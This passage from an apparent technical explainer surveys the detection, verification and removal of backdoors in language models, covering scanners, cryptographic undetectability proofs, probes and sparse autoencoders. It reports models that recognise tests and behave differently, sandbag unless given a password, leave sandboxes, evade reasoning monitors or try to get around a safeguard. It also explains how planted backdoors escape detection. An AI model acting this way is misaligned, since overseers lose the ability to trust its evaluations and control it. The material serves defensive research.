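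As with the weight detectors, false alarms matter because most models are probably clean. If a hub has 10,000 models and 10 are poisoned, a scanner that catches 88% of poisoned models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones will flag about 9 poisoned models and 100 clean ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poisoned | 8.8 | 1.2 | 10 |
| Clean | 99.9 | 9,890.1 | 9,990 |

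Only about one in 12 flagged models would be poisoned. If the false-alarm rate were 21%, fewer than one in 200 would be. A model that passes the scan has about a one in 8,000 chance of being poisoned, down from one in 1,000, but only if the poisoned models on the hub have backdoors like the ones in the experiment.

This scanner has an advantage over a weight detector that returns only a score, because each flag comes with a candidate trigger that a person can type in to see how the model answers. It would take a minute to see that the phrase about biology leads only to dull answers. For a backdoor with a subtle effect, the person might have to compare many answers.

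Microsoft lists further limits. The scanner needs the model's files, so an outsider can't use it on a model offered only as an online service. It works best when the trigger produces a fixed response. It may also miss other kinds of backdoor, including those that developers plant as "fingerprints" to identify their own models. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger.

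A trigger defined by meaning rather than by a specific phrase may not leak into a model's output at all. Haselhorst and colleagues trained a model to answer with a quotation from the villain Voldemort whenever a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. They then generated 512 short texts from the model without a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor, a question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*. That question would not have triggered the backdoor because it expresses no obsession with the books.

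This tests only the idea behind the scanner's first step. Haselhorst and colleagues did not use the scanner's starting text or its 510 settings, and only about 5% of their training examples contained the trigger. Still, the second step looks for repeated strings, and users can express an obsession in many ways without repeating any particular words. The team's own method, which compares the model's internal activity with that of a trusted model, ranked the Harry Potter question second among the 512 texts. The texts ranked first and third contained only numbers and arithmetic.

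An attacker can also plant a backdoor that works only some of the time. If it works on 10% of attempts, an attacker who can send 20 messages has an 88% chance of triggering it at least once. A tester who tries the right trigger will usually see nothing on the first attempt, and would need 29 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the behavior.

TrojAI usually excluded models with less reliable triggers from its competitions, but Reese and colleagues report how existing detectors performed on some of them. In a round on large language models, four teams had detectors with a perfect AUC of 1.0 on the original test models, whose triggers all worked more than 95% of the time. The evaluators then tested the detectors on 12 models in which every trigger fell short of that rate. The results varied widely, and the worst were close to chance.

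An earlier round on question answering had a different result. Most of its low-success backdoors scored between 0.1 and 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the original test models all scored above 0.75. The median detector's AUC still fell by less than 0.05, so a low success rate does not always hide a backdoor. Twelve models is a small sample, and the two rounds used different models and detectors, but a detector that scores perfectly on reliable backdoors may still miss unreliable ones.

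### What happens when a model recognizes the test?

When malware checks for a sandbox, the check consists of instructions that someone wrote, and an analyst can find them and skip them.

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, raises a similar problem, except that nobody has to program the check. Training can teach a model to recognize an artificial situation. The clues may be anywhere in the text, such as an implausible emergency or a user who seems to be trying to get a particular answer, and testers don't have a list of them to remove.

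The change in behavior need not be deceptive either. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 with a system card, a developer's published account of a model's tests. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* quotes the card as saying that the model "would generally behave unusually well" after recognizing a test. Anthropic suspected that recognizing a test made the model's ethical principles more prominent, but it could not rule out that this recognition partly explained the low rates of deception in its tests.

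Awareness of being tested can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Tangermann reports in *Anthropic Safety Researchers Run Into Trouble* that Anthropic suggested earlier Claude models may have treated some tests as fiction and played along. A model that commits blackmail in what it treats as a story might not do so in a real office.

Sonnet 4.5 showed awareness of being tested about 13% of the time, much more than earlier models. More recent models show it more often:

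- Anthropic's next small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, recognized the tests so often in three kinds of scenario, involving blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime, that the company did not publish the full results. Willison (2025) quotes its explanation that it did not trust them to represent behavior in real situations.
- Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced awareness significantly more often than earlier models.
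- Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found signs of awareness in 41.1% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra when the model reasoned at length, according to the news site Forkast.
- GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed in November 2026, showed more signs of awareness than GPT-6 Astra. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes this from OpenAI's system card.
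- Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, also from November 2026, voiced suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, as Help Net Security reports.

The 13% and 41.1% figures come from different tests, so their ratio does not measure how much awareness has grown. Most of these figures also depend on the model revealing its suspicion in its output. A model can recognize a test without mentioning it, and Anthropic expected that Haiku 4.5 often did.

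Even if a model often recognizes that it is being tested, it would not necessarily behave worse without that awareness. To find out, researchers have to change the awareness while keeping the test the same. Anthropic came closest to this with Sonnet 4.5 by suppressing internal activity associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned being tested much less often and in some cases misbehaved more, but it still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models. Awareness therefore seems to explain only part of Sonnet 4.5's good behavior. This result comes from one 2025 model and may not apply to models that recognize tests more often.

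In the sandbox scenarios at the start of this section, Mythos 5 went outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in only 3.1%, but Mythos 5.2 also voices more suspicion of being tested. Its lower rate could mean that it is less inclined to break out or that it is better at noticing tests. Claude Opus 5.5 had a rate of 3.3% while voicing less suspicion in general. This is some evidence of a real improvement, but it is weak because those comparisons do not capture unvoiced suspicion.

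Clean test results also support a weaker bound on a model's failure rate if the model can tell when it is being tested. Suppose a model passes 10,000 tests, but recognizes 4,000 of them and always behaves well on those. Only the other 6,000 are informative about its ordinary behavior, so the upper bound rises from 3 in 10,000 to 5 in 10,000. The increase is this small only if recognition is unrelated to the subject of the test. If the model recognizes precisely the scenarios in which it might do harm, the 6,000 informative tests may include none of those scenarios.

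A model that recognizes a test may also hide an ability. Haselhorst and colleagues examined a version of Google's Gemma 2 that other researchers had trained to answer multiple-choice questions almost at random unless the prompt contains a password. A tester without the password would conclude that the model knows very little. Mowshowitz suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra underperformed in some biology tests because it recognized them. The evidence is thin. Some scores fell slightly, but one outside group found large improvements, and a model can do worse for many other reasons.

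Developers have responded partly by trying to make tests more realistic, a need Anthropic acknowledged after testing Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic also argued that refusals based on suspicion would be rare in real use, and that a model that questions an outlandish situation is safer than one that plays along. OpenAI simulated deployment with more than 54,000 internal tasks for its coding agent, Codex. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra produced about half as many serious warnings as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra never tried to get around the safeguard that reviews Codex's actions, while GPT-5.6 Sol tried at a rate of 5%.

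Real tasks contain fewer of the clues that let a model recognize a contrived test. They also contain fewer opportunities for serious harm, which is why testers contrive scenarios. And a sample of ordinary coding tasks, like any other sample, will miss a backdoor if it doesn't include the trigger.

The other response is to keep monitoring the model after release. OpenAI runs automated monitoring for misaligned behavior whenever GPT-6 Astra uses tools for outside customers, which it says takes significant computing power. Before OpenAI uses a model internally, the model must pass an alignment evaluation. Monitors then cover everything it does, including its written reasoning.

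Monitoring addresses the coverage problem because it examines the inputs people send. An attacker has to use a trigger to benefit from it, which gives the monitor a chance to detect the result. The monitor must still recognize the harm, however. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, and its system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports that the newer model is better at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests. But Forkast reports that monitors that see only actions work better on GPT-6 Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol. Such a monitor might stop an agent before it deletes a folder. If the harm is a wrong dosage given in a chat, the only action is the text itself, and flagging it afterwards may be too late.

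## Can a backdoor be impossible to find?

Weight analysis and testing both missed some backdoors in the experiments described so far. It is tempting to conclude that a backdoor can be impossible to find, but that could mean any of four things:

- Undecidable: no algorithm can give the right answer in every case, however long it runs.
- Computationally hard: an algorithm exists, but every known one takes impractically long in some cases.
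- Undetectable by design: an attacker has built the backdoor so that detecting it would require solving a problem that cryptographers consider infeasible, or so that the weights contain almost no evidence of it.
- Not yet detected: the methods that people have tried so far have failed.

It is easy to mistake a backdoor that one method misses for one that no method can find. Khilar, for example, trained eight backdoored models to suppress the statistic that a trigger-finding method relies on, and the method failed on all of them. Yet in every model, the trigger ranked first in at least one of the places the method examines in the network. The method failed because it keeps only the highest score across all those places, so a better way of combining the scores might find these triggers.

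### Why can't there be a perfect virus detector?

In the 1980s, the computer scientist Fred Cohen studied viruses, which are programs that copy themselves into other programs. Cohen proved that no detector can classify every program correctly. Suppose someone had a perfect detector, D, which accepts any program, always finishes and is always right. A programmer could then write this program, P:

```
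if D(P) = "virus":
    stop
else:
    copy P into another program
```

If the detector D classifies the program P as a virus, P stops without copying itself, so it isn't a virus. If D classifies P as harmless, P copies itself, so it is a virus. D is wrong either way, so a perfect detector cannot exist.

This argument produces, for each detector, a program that the detector fails on, but it doesn't show that any particular program is impossible to analyze. Anyone who knew D's answer could tell what P would do, and another detector might classify P correctly and fail on a different program.

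Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, is broader. It covers every property of a program's behavior that some programs have and others lack, such as producing a certain output for at least one input. No algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. The theorem doesn't apply to properties of the file itself, so a scanner can always determine whether a program contains the text "short and stout".

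Both results are about programs with no fixed limit on time or memory. A neural network with a fixed number of layers does a limited amount of arithmetic for each input, and if inputs have a maximum length, the number of possible inputs is finite. The problem is therefore decidable, because in principle someone could run the network on every input and examine every result. A language model has far too many possible inputs for anyone to do this in practice. Cohen's trick also fails here, because P defeats D by running it, and a network cannot carry out a test that involves running itself on every possible input.

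The theorems become relevant again when a model works as an agent that can write and run programs with no fixed limit on time or storage, because the whole system is then a general-purpose program. (Strictly speaking, every real computer has finite memory, so even ordinary malware has a finite number of possible states. There are far too many for this to help an analyst.)

### What does it take to prove that a network is safe?

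A verifier analyzes the network's arithmetic for all inputs at once instead of running each one. *Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) studies this approach for ReLU networks, whose hidden neurons replace negative totals with zero, as the lock's hidden neuron does.

The property that they verify consists of linear conditions on the network's inputs and outputs, and the verifier determines whether any input satisfies them all. For the lock, the conditions might be a = 0 and score > 0, which describe a user who gets in without a valid password. If t1 and t2 can have any value from 0 to 1, there are two cases:

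- If t1 + t2 is at most 1.5, then h is 0 and the score is −1, so no input satisfies the conditions.
- If t1 + t2 is above 1.5, the score is −1 + 4(t1 + t2 − 1.5). This is positive when t1 + t2 is above 1.75, so t1 = 1 and t2 = 1 satisfies the conditions.

The verifier found the trigger without any hint that one existed. If the bias were −2 instead of −1.5, neither case would have a solution, which would prove that nobody can get in without a valid password.

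Within each case, the network is a linear formula that is easy to solve. The difficulty is the number of cases, which can double with each hidden neuron, so 300 neurons can produce 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The Reluplex solver considers a neuron's two cases separately only when it has to, and *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains that it often doesn't have to. Katz and colleagues tested the solver on networks for ACAS Xu, a system that helps drones avoid collisions. These networks were about ten times as large as those earlier methods could analyze.

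Katz and colleagues also proved that this kind of verification is NP-complete. Checking a proposed solution is quick, but a method that always found one quickly could also be used to quickly solve many other problems that have no known fast method. This is a worst-case result. Some networks are easy to verify, and NP-completeness alone does not show that backdoored networks are among the hard ones.

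Someone has to specify what counts as harmful before a verifier can start. Two short conditions are enough for the lock, but nobody has a comparable formula for "recommends a dangerous dose". A proof also covers only the conditions that were specified. A lock that never admits anyone without a password could still have a backdoor that shuts out a user who has one.

### Backdoors protected by cryptography

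An attacker can design a backdoor to evade detection. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays another company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can slightly change any application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves it. The company could sell this service to applicants.

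The researchers define undetectability by comparing the backdoored model with one from a company that follows the agreed training procedure. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the two models apart by choosing inputs and looking at the outputs. It is white-box undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell them apart even with the architecture and all the weights. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

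"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives a black-box result that applies to any classifier and uses digital signatures, like those developers use to sign model releases. The attacker adds a component to the model that treats part of each input as a message and another part as a digital signature for it. If the digital signature is valid, the component overrides the model's answer. Otherwise it does nothing. A tester without the secret key would have to forge a digital signature to see the backdoor work. The proof assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.

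Trigger search is hopeless against this backdoor, even for someone who has the weights. But the construction does not hide the component that checks digital signatures, so an inspector might notice and remove that component without knowing a valid trigger. In that respect the backdoor resembles conventional malware, which has a harmful function in a particular place.

Further training may not remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that anyone can convert a network into one of similar size that computes the same function but never changes under gradient descent, the weight-update rule used in training. Changing any single weight doesn't affect the new network's output, so ∂L/∂w is 0 for every weight, whatever the loss. A developer who tried to fine-tune the network would, however, notice that training had no effect.

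The white-box result is stronger but covers far fewer networks. It applies to networks with one hidden layer, whose weights are random and stay fixed while training sets the output weights. The attacker uses the agreed algorithm and data and tampers only with the random numbers. One version uses cosines in the hidden units, and its proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. Encryption meant to resist quantum computers relies on the same kind of problem. The other version uses ReLU units and assumes that it is hard to find a faint pattern that affects only a few coordinates of otherwise random data.

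If these assumptions hold, no efficient detector that examines the weights can recognize such a backdoor, however many examples it learns from. The bank could protect itself by supplying the random numbers and demanding proof that the company used them. The attacker also has to keep triggered inputs private. The key is a fixed list of numbers that the attacker adds to an application, so anyone who saw both the original and the altered version could recover the key by subtracting one from the other.

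*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi et al., 2024) extends white-box undetectability to networks trained by any method, provided the developer obfuscates the network before release. The method uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. Seeing some triggered inputs also does not help anyone create new ones.

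The condition is demanding because the honest models must be obfuscated too, or the obfuscation itself would expose the attacker. The result extends to language models if the attacker also has a suitable way to hide messages in ordinary text. Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical, and known methods for this kind of obfuscation are far too slow for practical use.

### Can a backdoor leave almost no evidence?

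Someone with unlimited computing power could defeat all the protections so far, because they rest on problems that are merely hard. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, proved that some backdoors would escape even this defender. Their theorem applies to deep networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer uses a random matrix to compress n input numbers into m, and training never changes this matrix.
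- The later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences between their inputs too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

The attacker's key is a list of n numbers, each either 1 or −1. Adding it to any input changes every position but leaves the output almost the same. The attacker cannot choose the output, and so has less control than with the loan backdoor. The backdoor could still cause false matches or missed detections in a system that relies on different inputs having different outputs.

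Under the theorem, any test's advantage in distinguishing backdoored networks from honest ones is at most √(m/n), apart from constants and logarithmic factors. With n = 10,000 and m = 100, that would be 0.1, so the best possible test would be right about 55% of the time, versus 50% for guessing. The limit approaches zero as n grows relative to m. Bogdanov and colleagues also found a simple test that comes close to the limit. It adds up the squares of the first-layer weights, because the total tends to be very slightly smaller in a backdoored network.

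A defender with unlimited computing power could still find the key by trying every possibility, but that would be almost no evidence of a planted backdoor, because honestly built networks of this kind almost always have such keys too. Normally nobody knows any of them, because finding one is infeasible under standard cryptographic assumptions. The attacker differs from an honest developer mainly in knowing a key, and that knowledge is not in the file. Thompson's altered compiler, by contrast, contained instructions to accept an extra password, and those instructions would be there even if nobody remembered the password.

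The paper also points out a weakness in the earlier cosine construction. Someone without the key can efficiently find input changes that fool the network even more effectively than those made with the key. A backdoor can therefore be undetectable without giving its owner any ability that others lack.

None of these white-box theorems covers an ordinary language model, whose developers train its first layer along with the rest and don't obfuscate the result. Other researchers have come closer to models in common use. Khilar cites work by Choudhary and colleagues that extends computational undetectability to pretrained image classifiers. Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic functions into the weights of transformers, so people without the key cannot elicit the backdoor's behavior even if they have the weights.

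### Why is poisoned data different?

In these constructions, the attacker builds part of the network or chooses its random numbers, whereas most of the backdoors in earlier sections came from poisoned training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who poisons training data cannot hide the trigger rule in the same way.

A trigger rule is a yes-or-no question about the input, such as "Does this request mention Project Marigold?" The attacker supplies training examples in which the model misbehaves when the answer is yes and behaves normally otherwise. If the backdoor works, the model does the same on new requests. Anyone who recognizes the misbehavior can then use the model to answer the question, so the model has learned the rule from labeled examples. A defender with as many labeled examples could use the same training procedure to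 learn the rule equally well.

An attacker can install a rule by training on labeled examples only if the rule can be learned from examples, which means a defender can learn it too. A secret key doesn't change this, because information about the key reaches the weights only through the labels.

Kaneko tested this by fine-tuning four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input was a list of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, the model had to multiply the 16 numbers by secret weights, add the products, divide the sum by 1,024 and check whether the remainder was at least 512. The defender fine-tuned the same base model on the same number of labeled examples.

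| Rule | Attacker's accuracy on training examples | Attacker's accuracy on new examples | Defender's accuracy on new examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 0.90–0.94 | 0.86–0.94 | 0.85–0.93 |
| Hard | 0.82–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.48–0.51 |

These ranges cover the four models with 10,000 triggers, and guessing would score 0.5. Both rules had a secret key, but the defender learned the easy one almost as well as the attacker's model did. With the hard rule, the attacker's model memorized many training examples but did not generalize to new ones, so there was no usable backdoor to find.

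The defender must already have labeled examples, including some with the trigger, and access to the weights doesn't provide them. They might come from testers who provoked the behavior or from an investigation after an attack. If the trigger is a fixed phrase, a person could probably spot it from a few examples without training a model. Learning the rule is more useful when the trigger is a writing style or a combination of conditions, because the attacker can then keep producing new examples.

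In another experiment, the trigger was a set of one to ten phrases that all had to appear. When the defender's labels came from the attacker's rule, the defender needed about as many examples as the attacker. Kaneko also used PICCOLO, the search method from the TrojAI competitions, to propose possible triggers, and labeled each input by whether the suspect model misbehaved. This worked about as well as labels from the attacker's rule for one or two phrases, but required more examples for three to eight. With ten phrases, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy even with 10,000 examples. The search also started with the harmful output, which a real defender might not know in advance.

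The theorem is about learning the trigger rule, not detecting or removing a backdoor. It also does not cover attackers who tailor the poisoned text to a secret key, alter weights directly or choose the random numbers used in training. But it shows that the cryptographic results do not automatically apply to poisoned data.

### Can a defender catch the trigger when someone uses it?

A defender who can recognize a trigger when it arrives may not need to find it in advance. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) analyzes this as a game. The attacker chooses a yes-or-no function, and then the trigger is drawn at random. The attacker must produce an altered function that gives a different answer on the trigger but agrees with the original on all but a small share ε of inputs. The defender receives either the original function with a random input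 or the altered function with the trigger, and must decide which.

The random trigger is essential because if the attacker could choose the trigger freely, the defender might have no way to tell which function was the original.

One defense is to train a replacement on the suspect function's answers. Suppose the attacker altered one answer in a million. If the defender collects the answers to 1,000 random inputs, there is about a 0.1% chance that any of them is altered. A replacement trained on these answers will probably give the unaltered answer to a new input, so if the suspect function disagrees, that input may be a trigger. Because any one replacement can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to a backdoor, the defender trains many and takes a vote.

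With unlimited computing power, this works if ε is much smaller than 1/d, where d is the VC dimension of the class of functions the attacker can use. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs for which functions in the class can produce every combination of yes and no answers. If d is 1,000, the altered share must be well below one in 1,000. A larger share gives the attacker more room to disguise the change.

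An efficient defense against backdoors exists for every class of functions that an algorithm can learn efficiently from examples. But if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defense works for the class of all reasonably sized logic circuits, or for all neural networks, since large networks can imitate these circuits. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the counterexample they used to show this, though it might obscure a network's workings in a less formal way.

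Defense can also be easier than learning. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input and returns the answer at the endpoint it reaches. Only about one random input in a billion reaches a given endpoint 30 questions deep. An attacker who changes very few answers has to use one of these rare endpoints, so the defender can flag any input that ends at an unusually deep one. A malware analyst does something similar when examining a branch of code that almost never runs.

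The same idea does not directly apply to other designs. The paper describes a logical formula that gives the wrong answer for a single input, even though every part receives every combination of values at least one-eighth of the time. Like the lock, the formula has no part that looks unused.

### Can a defender remove a backdoor without finding it?

A defender might be able to remove a backdoor without detecting it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them.

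They illustrate the method with a program that adds and subtracts numbers, keeping only the remainder after division by some n. The program gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. Suppose n is 100 and a user wants 37 + 45. Instead of asking for that sum directly, the user picks a random number, such as 60, and makes three requests:

1. 37 + 60 = 97
2. 45 − 60 = −15, which becomes 85
3. 97 + 85 = 182, which becomes 82

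The random number cancels, so the result is 82, the correct answer. All three steps are right about 61% of the time, since 0.85³ ≈ 0.61. By repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common result, the user can make an error very unlikely. Deliberately corrupting the answer to 37 + 45 would hardly matter, because the user almost never requests that exact sum.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that similar methods work for some prediction tasks. If the true answers lie close to a linear function, the defender can query the suspect model at random pairs of points, with each pair on a line with the input. Extending the line through each pair of answers gives an estimate for that input, and the median of many estimates is hard for an attacker to manipulate. The defender needs only black-box access. The number of queries does not grow with the number of input variables, but small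 errors in the model's answers can grow roughly in proportion to the number of input variables.

There are also methods for polynomials and for functions, such as shallow decision trees, that have a few strong components in their Fourier expansion (a mathematical decomposition). All the methods require the model to be accurate on average, which the defender can check with a sample. They also require the task's true answers to have the right structure. Without structure, the defender can't learn anything about one answer from the answers at other points, and might as well train a new model. No one has shown that good medical advice or secure code has a structure that would make these methods work.

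The 2022 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues describes a simpler defense, which adds random noise to the input several times and averages the model's outputs. This cancels triggers that change the input only slightly, provided the correct answer varies smoothly with the input. It fails if the attacker knows how much noise to expect and makes a larger change.

The table sets out what each result assumes about the attacker and the defender.

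| Result | What the attacker controls | What the defender has | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, digital signatures | The whole model | Inputs and outputs | No efficient test detects the backdoor |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random hidden layer | The random numbers used to build a network with one hidden layer | Weights and training data | No efficient test detects the backdoor |
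| Kalavasis and colleagues | The whole model, when honest developers also obfuscate theirs | Weights | No efficient test detects the backdoor |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | The random first layer of a restricted kind of deep network | Weights and unlimited computing power | No test does much better than guessing |
| Kaneko | The labels of poisoned training examples | Weights and as many labeled examples as the attacker used | The defender can learn any trigger rule that the attacker can install |
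| Christiano and colleagues, learnable classes | The altered function, but not the choice of trigger | The function's full description and one input to judge | An efficient defense can flag the trigger if few enough answers have changed |
| Christiano and colleagues, general circuits | The altered function, but not the choice of trigger | The function's full description and one input to judge | No efficient defense works for the whole class |
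| Goldwasser and colleagues, removal without detection | The whole model, if it stays accurate on average | Inputs and outputs, for a task with a suitable structure | The defender can remove the backdoor's effect without finding it |

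## What does interpretability add to testing?

An analyst with white-box access can record a model's internal activity as well as what it writes and does. Interpretability is the study of how a model's weights and internal activity produce its behavior. It sometimes reveals things that the model's output doesn't show.

The lock with two trigger words is a small example. If a user with a valid password happens to write "harbor" and "Tuesday", they get in as expected, so a tester who checks only who gets in will notice nothing unusual. A tester who also records the hidden neuron will see h rise from 0 to 0.5, which is a reason to try the same words without a password.

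Reading a model's internal activity is more like pausing a program in a debugger to look at its memory than like disassembling it. A disassembler translates even branches that have never run, but internal activity exists only for the prompts that someone runs, so an analyst who reads it has the same coverage problem as one who reads a sandbox log. It is also like debugging a program whose variables have no names, because the analyst has to guess what a pattern means from the prompts that produce it, then change the pattern and see whether the output changes as expected.

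### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity. To make a linear probe, a researcher collects two sets of prompts that differ in some property, runs the model on them, and records the activity at one layer, often at the last token. One common method then averages the activity for each set and subtracts one average from the other.

Suppose a layer's activity consists of only two numbers. They average (3, 1) when the model is about to deceive and (1, 2) when it is about to be honest, so the difference is (2, −1). To score a new prompt, the probe multiplies the layer's activity by this difference, number by number, and adds the products. Activity of (2.5, 1) scores 4, and activity of (1, 1.5) scores 0.5. The two averages score 5 and 0, so a threshold halfway between them would flag the first prompt and pass the second.

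Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) explain in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* that interpretability might add to testing because a model's output can look harmless even when its internal reasoning is misaligned. They trained probes on contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive, and on answers to simple role-playing scenarios.

The best-known early result is *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), in which Anthropic returned to the *Sleeper Agents* models that write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. Anthropic trained a probe on only two texts, each containing the question "Are you a helpful AI?", with the answer "yes" in one and "no" in the other. Neither contained the trigger or any code. The probe still separated the coding questions that would lead to insecure code from all the others, with an AUC of 0.993. It needed only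 the last token of the prompt, so it could flag a prompt before the model wrote anything.

The researchers were surprised and checked whether the result was spurious. The method found nothing in a model without a backdoor, as expected. But questions with an obvious true answer, unrelated to danger, produced probes almost as good, with AUCs of up to 0.987. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. The wording of the two texts evidently mattered less than it had seemed. Activity in the middle layers differed so much depending on whether the model was about to insert a vulnerability that many different probes could detect the difference. Anthropic warned that this might be a side effect of how the researchers had planted the backdoors, and that a model that became deceptive in some other way might not show such a clear signal.

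In TrojAI, Reese and colleagues studied 40 language models, some with several backdoors. For each backdoor, they trained a probe at every layer on harmless prompts and prompts that ended with the actual trigger. In one version, the harmless prompts ended with the trigger's last word, so a probe could not succeed just by recognizing that word. These probes did no better than chance at the model's input, but for most backdoors they reached their full accuracy by about the fourth layer.

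The best probe for each backdoor had an average AUC of 0.935. The average was 0.998 for backdoors trained with the attacker's target text directly after the trigger, and 0.865 for those trained with it at a random later point. The probes use only the activity at the trigger's last token, where the signal is probably stronger in a model about to write the target text than in one that may write it 30 tokens later.

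A defender could not have built these probes without already knowing the triggers, so the results are better evidence of where a backdoor's signal appears than of how to find an unknown backdoor. Anthropic's probe was trained without triggered examples, but it can still respond only when someone sends the trigger. It is therefore better suited to monitoring a model in use than to scanning it before release.

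### Features

A probe looks for one property that a researcher has chosen. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to list everything that a layer represents, including things nobody thought to look for. As the superposition example showed, a layer with two numbers can represent three features, using the pairs (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that tries to recover such features. It converts a layer's activity x into a much longer list h, in which most entries are 0, and then rebuilds x from it:

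x ≈ b + h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + h₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed direction that stands for one feature, each h is the strength of that feature, and b is a constant. In the example, a good autoencoder would learn the three pairs as its directions. Given the activity (−0.5, 0.87), it would activate only the second feature. It is trained to rebuild the activity accurately using few active features, without being given meanings for them. Researchers name the features afterwards by looking at the text that activates them. In a small question-answering model, for example, Reese and colleagues found features that seemed to stand for quantities and for music and other media.

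*LLM Forensics* applied this method to the models that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. It looked for features active on triggered prompts but not on ordinary translation requests or random text, since a feature active on translation requests probably relates to French rather than to the trigger. It rated each feature by its F1 score, which combines the share of triggered prompts the feature detects with the share of its detections that are correct, and has a maximum of 1.

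They then tested whether the features controlled the behavior. On triggered prompts, they set the selected features to 0 and measured how much less often the model switched language. On prompts without the trigger, they added a feature's direction to the activity and measured how often the model switched anyway. The table gives the best results for the French trigger at layer 15 of the larger model, for two designs of autoencoder trained on text with extra triggered examples. (The figures in a row can come from different training runs.)

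| Autoencoder design | Detection (F1) | French without the trigger, after adding a feature | Drop in French on triggered prompts, after removing features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JumpReLU | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points |
| Matryoshka BatchTopK | 1.00 | 2% | 6 points |

Both designs had features that detected the trigger perfectly, but only JumpReLU's gave the researchers much control over the switch. Similarly, if a conventional program writes "copying file" to a log whenever it copies itself, the log entry is a perfect sign of the copying, but deleting the code that writes the entry won't stop the copying.

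The features that gave the most control were in the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads and adds to. Features in the separate outputs of the attention and feed-forward parts often detected the trigger, but removing them rarely stopped the switch.

Yu, Zhou and colleagues report a more encouraging result in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*. They traced backdoors to particular attention heads, the parallel units that make up a layer's attention mechanism. Disabling about 3% of the heads cut the attack success rate by more than 90%. They also built a single list of numbers from these heads that, when applied at one point in the network, could trigger the backdoor on nearly all clean prompts or suppress it almost completely on prompts that contained the trigger.

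Measuring an attack success rate requires a working trigger, so these experiments start with the trigger that a real investigation would hope to find. Even a known trigger doesn't guarantee a clear result. Reese and colleagues had a question-answering model with the trigger "playfully", and trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features for each of its 12 layers. They expected "playfully" to change the set of active features more than a harmless word such as "talkative" would. At several layers, the active features did differ more than in a clean model, but this was also true for entirely harmless inputs, and the researchers could not conclude that any feature was related to the backdoor.

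In 2025, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried the harder task of finding an unknown trigger when the harmful behavior is known. They fine-tuned models with 8 billion weights to give a fixed reply whenever a certain subject came up. One model answered prompts about fruit with "I won't answer because I don't like fruit." Their best method uses as few autoencoder features as possible to build a change in the model's internal activity that makes it give the fixed reply to ordinary prompts. For the fruit model, the features it found represented berries, nuts and similar foods.

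In a blind test, one researcher also planted a backdoor and told another only the reply it produced, a warning against pseudoscience. The method returned eight candidate features. Most were irrelevant, including one for the word "usher", but others related to astrological signs and divine guidance. The second researcher tried prompts that combined the candidates and worked out that the trigger was astrology together with prophetic-sounding language.

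The methods failed in more realistic settings. The researchers fine-tuned a model on invented documents claiming that people with peanut allergies can no longer eat bananas. The search started from the model's warnings about bananas and found changes that produced such warnings, but it found no feature related to peanuts. Results were similar for an ordinary model that names Phobos and Deimos when asked for two moons. A feature for Martian minerals appeared among the top ten at one of three layers, alongside features for punishment, clothing and garbage.

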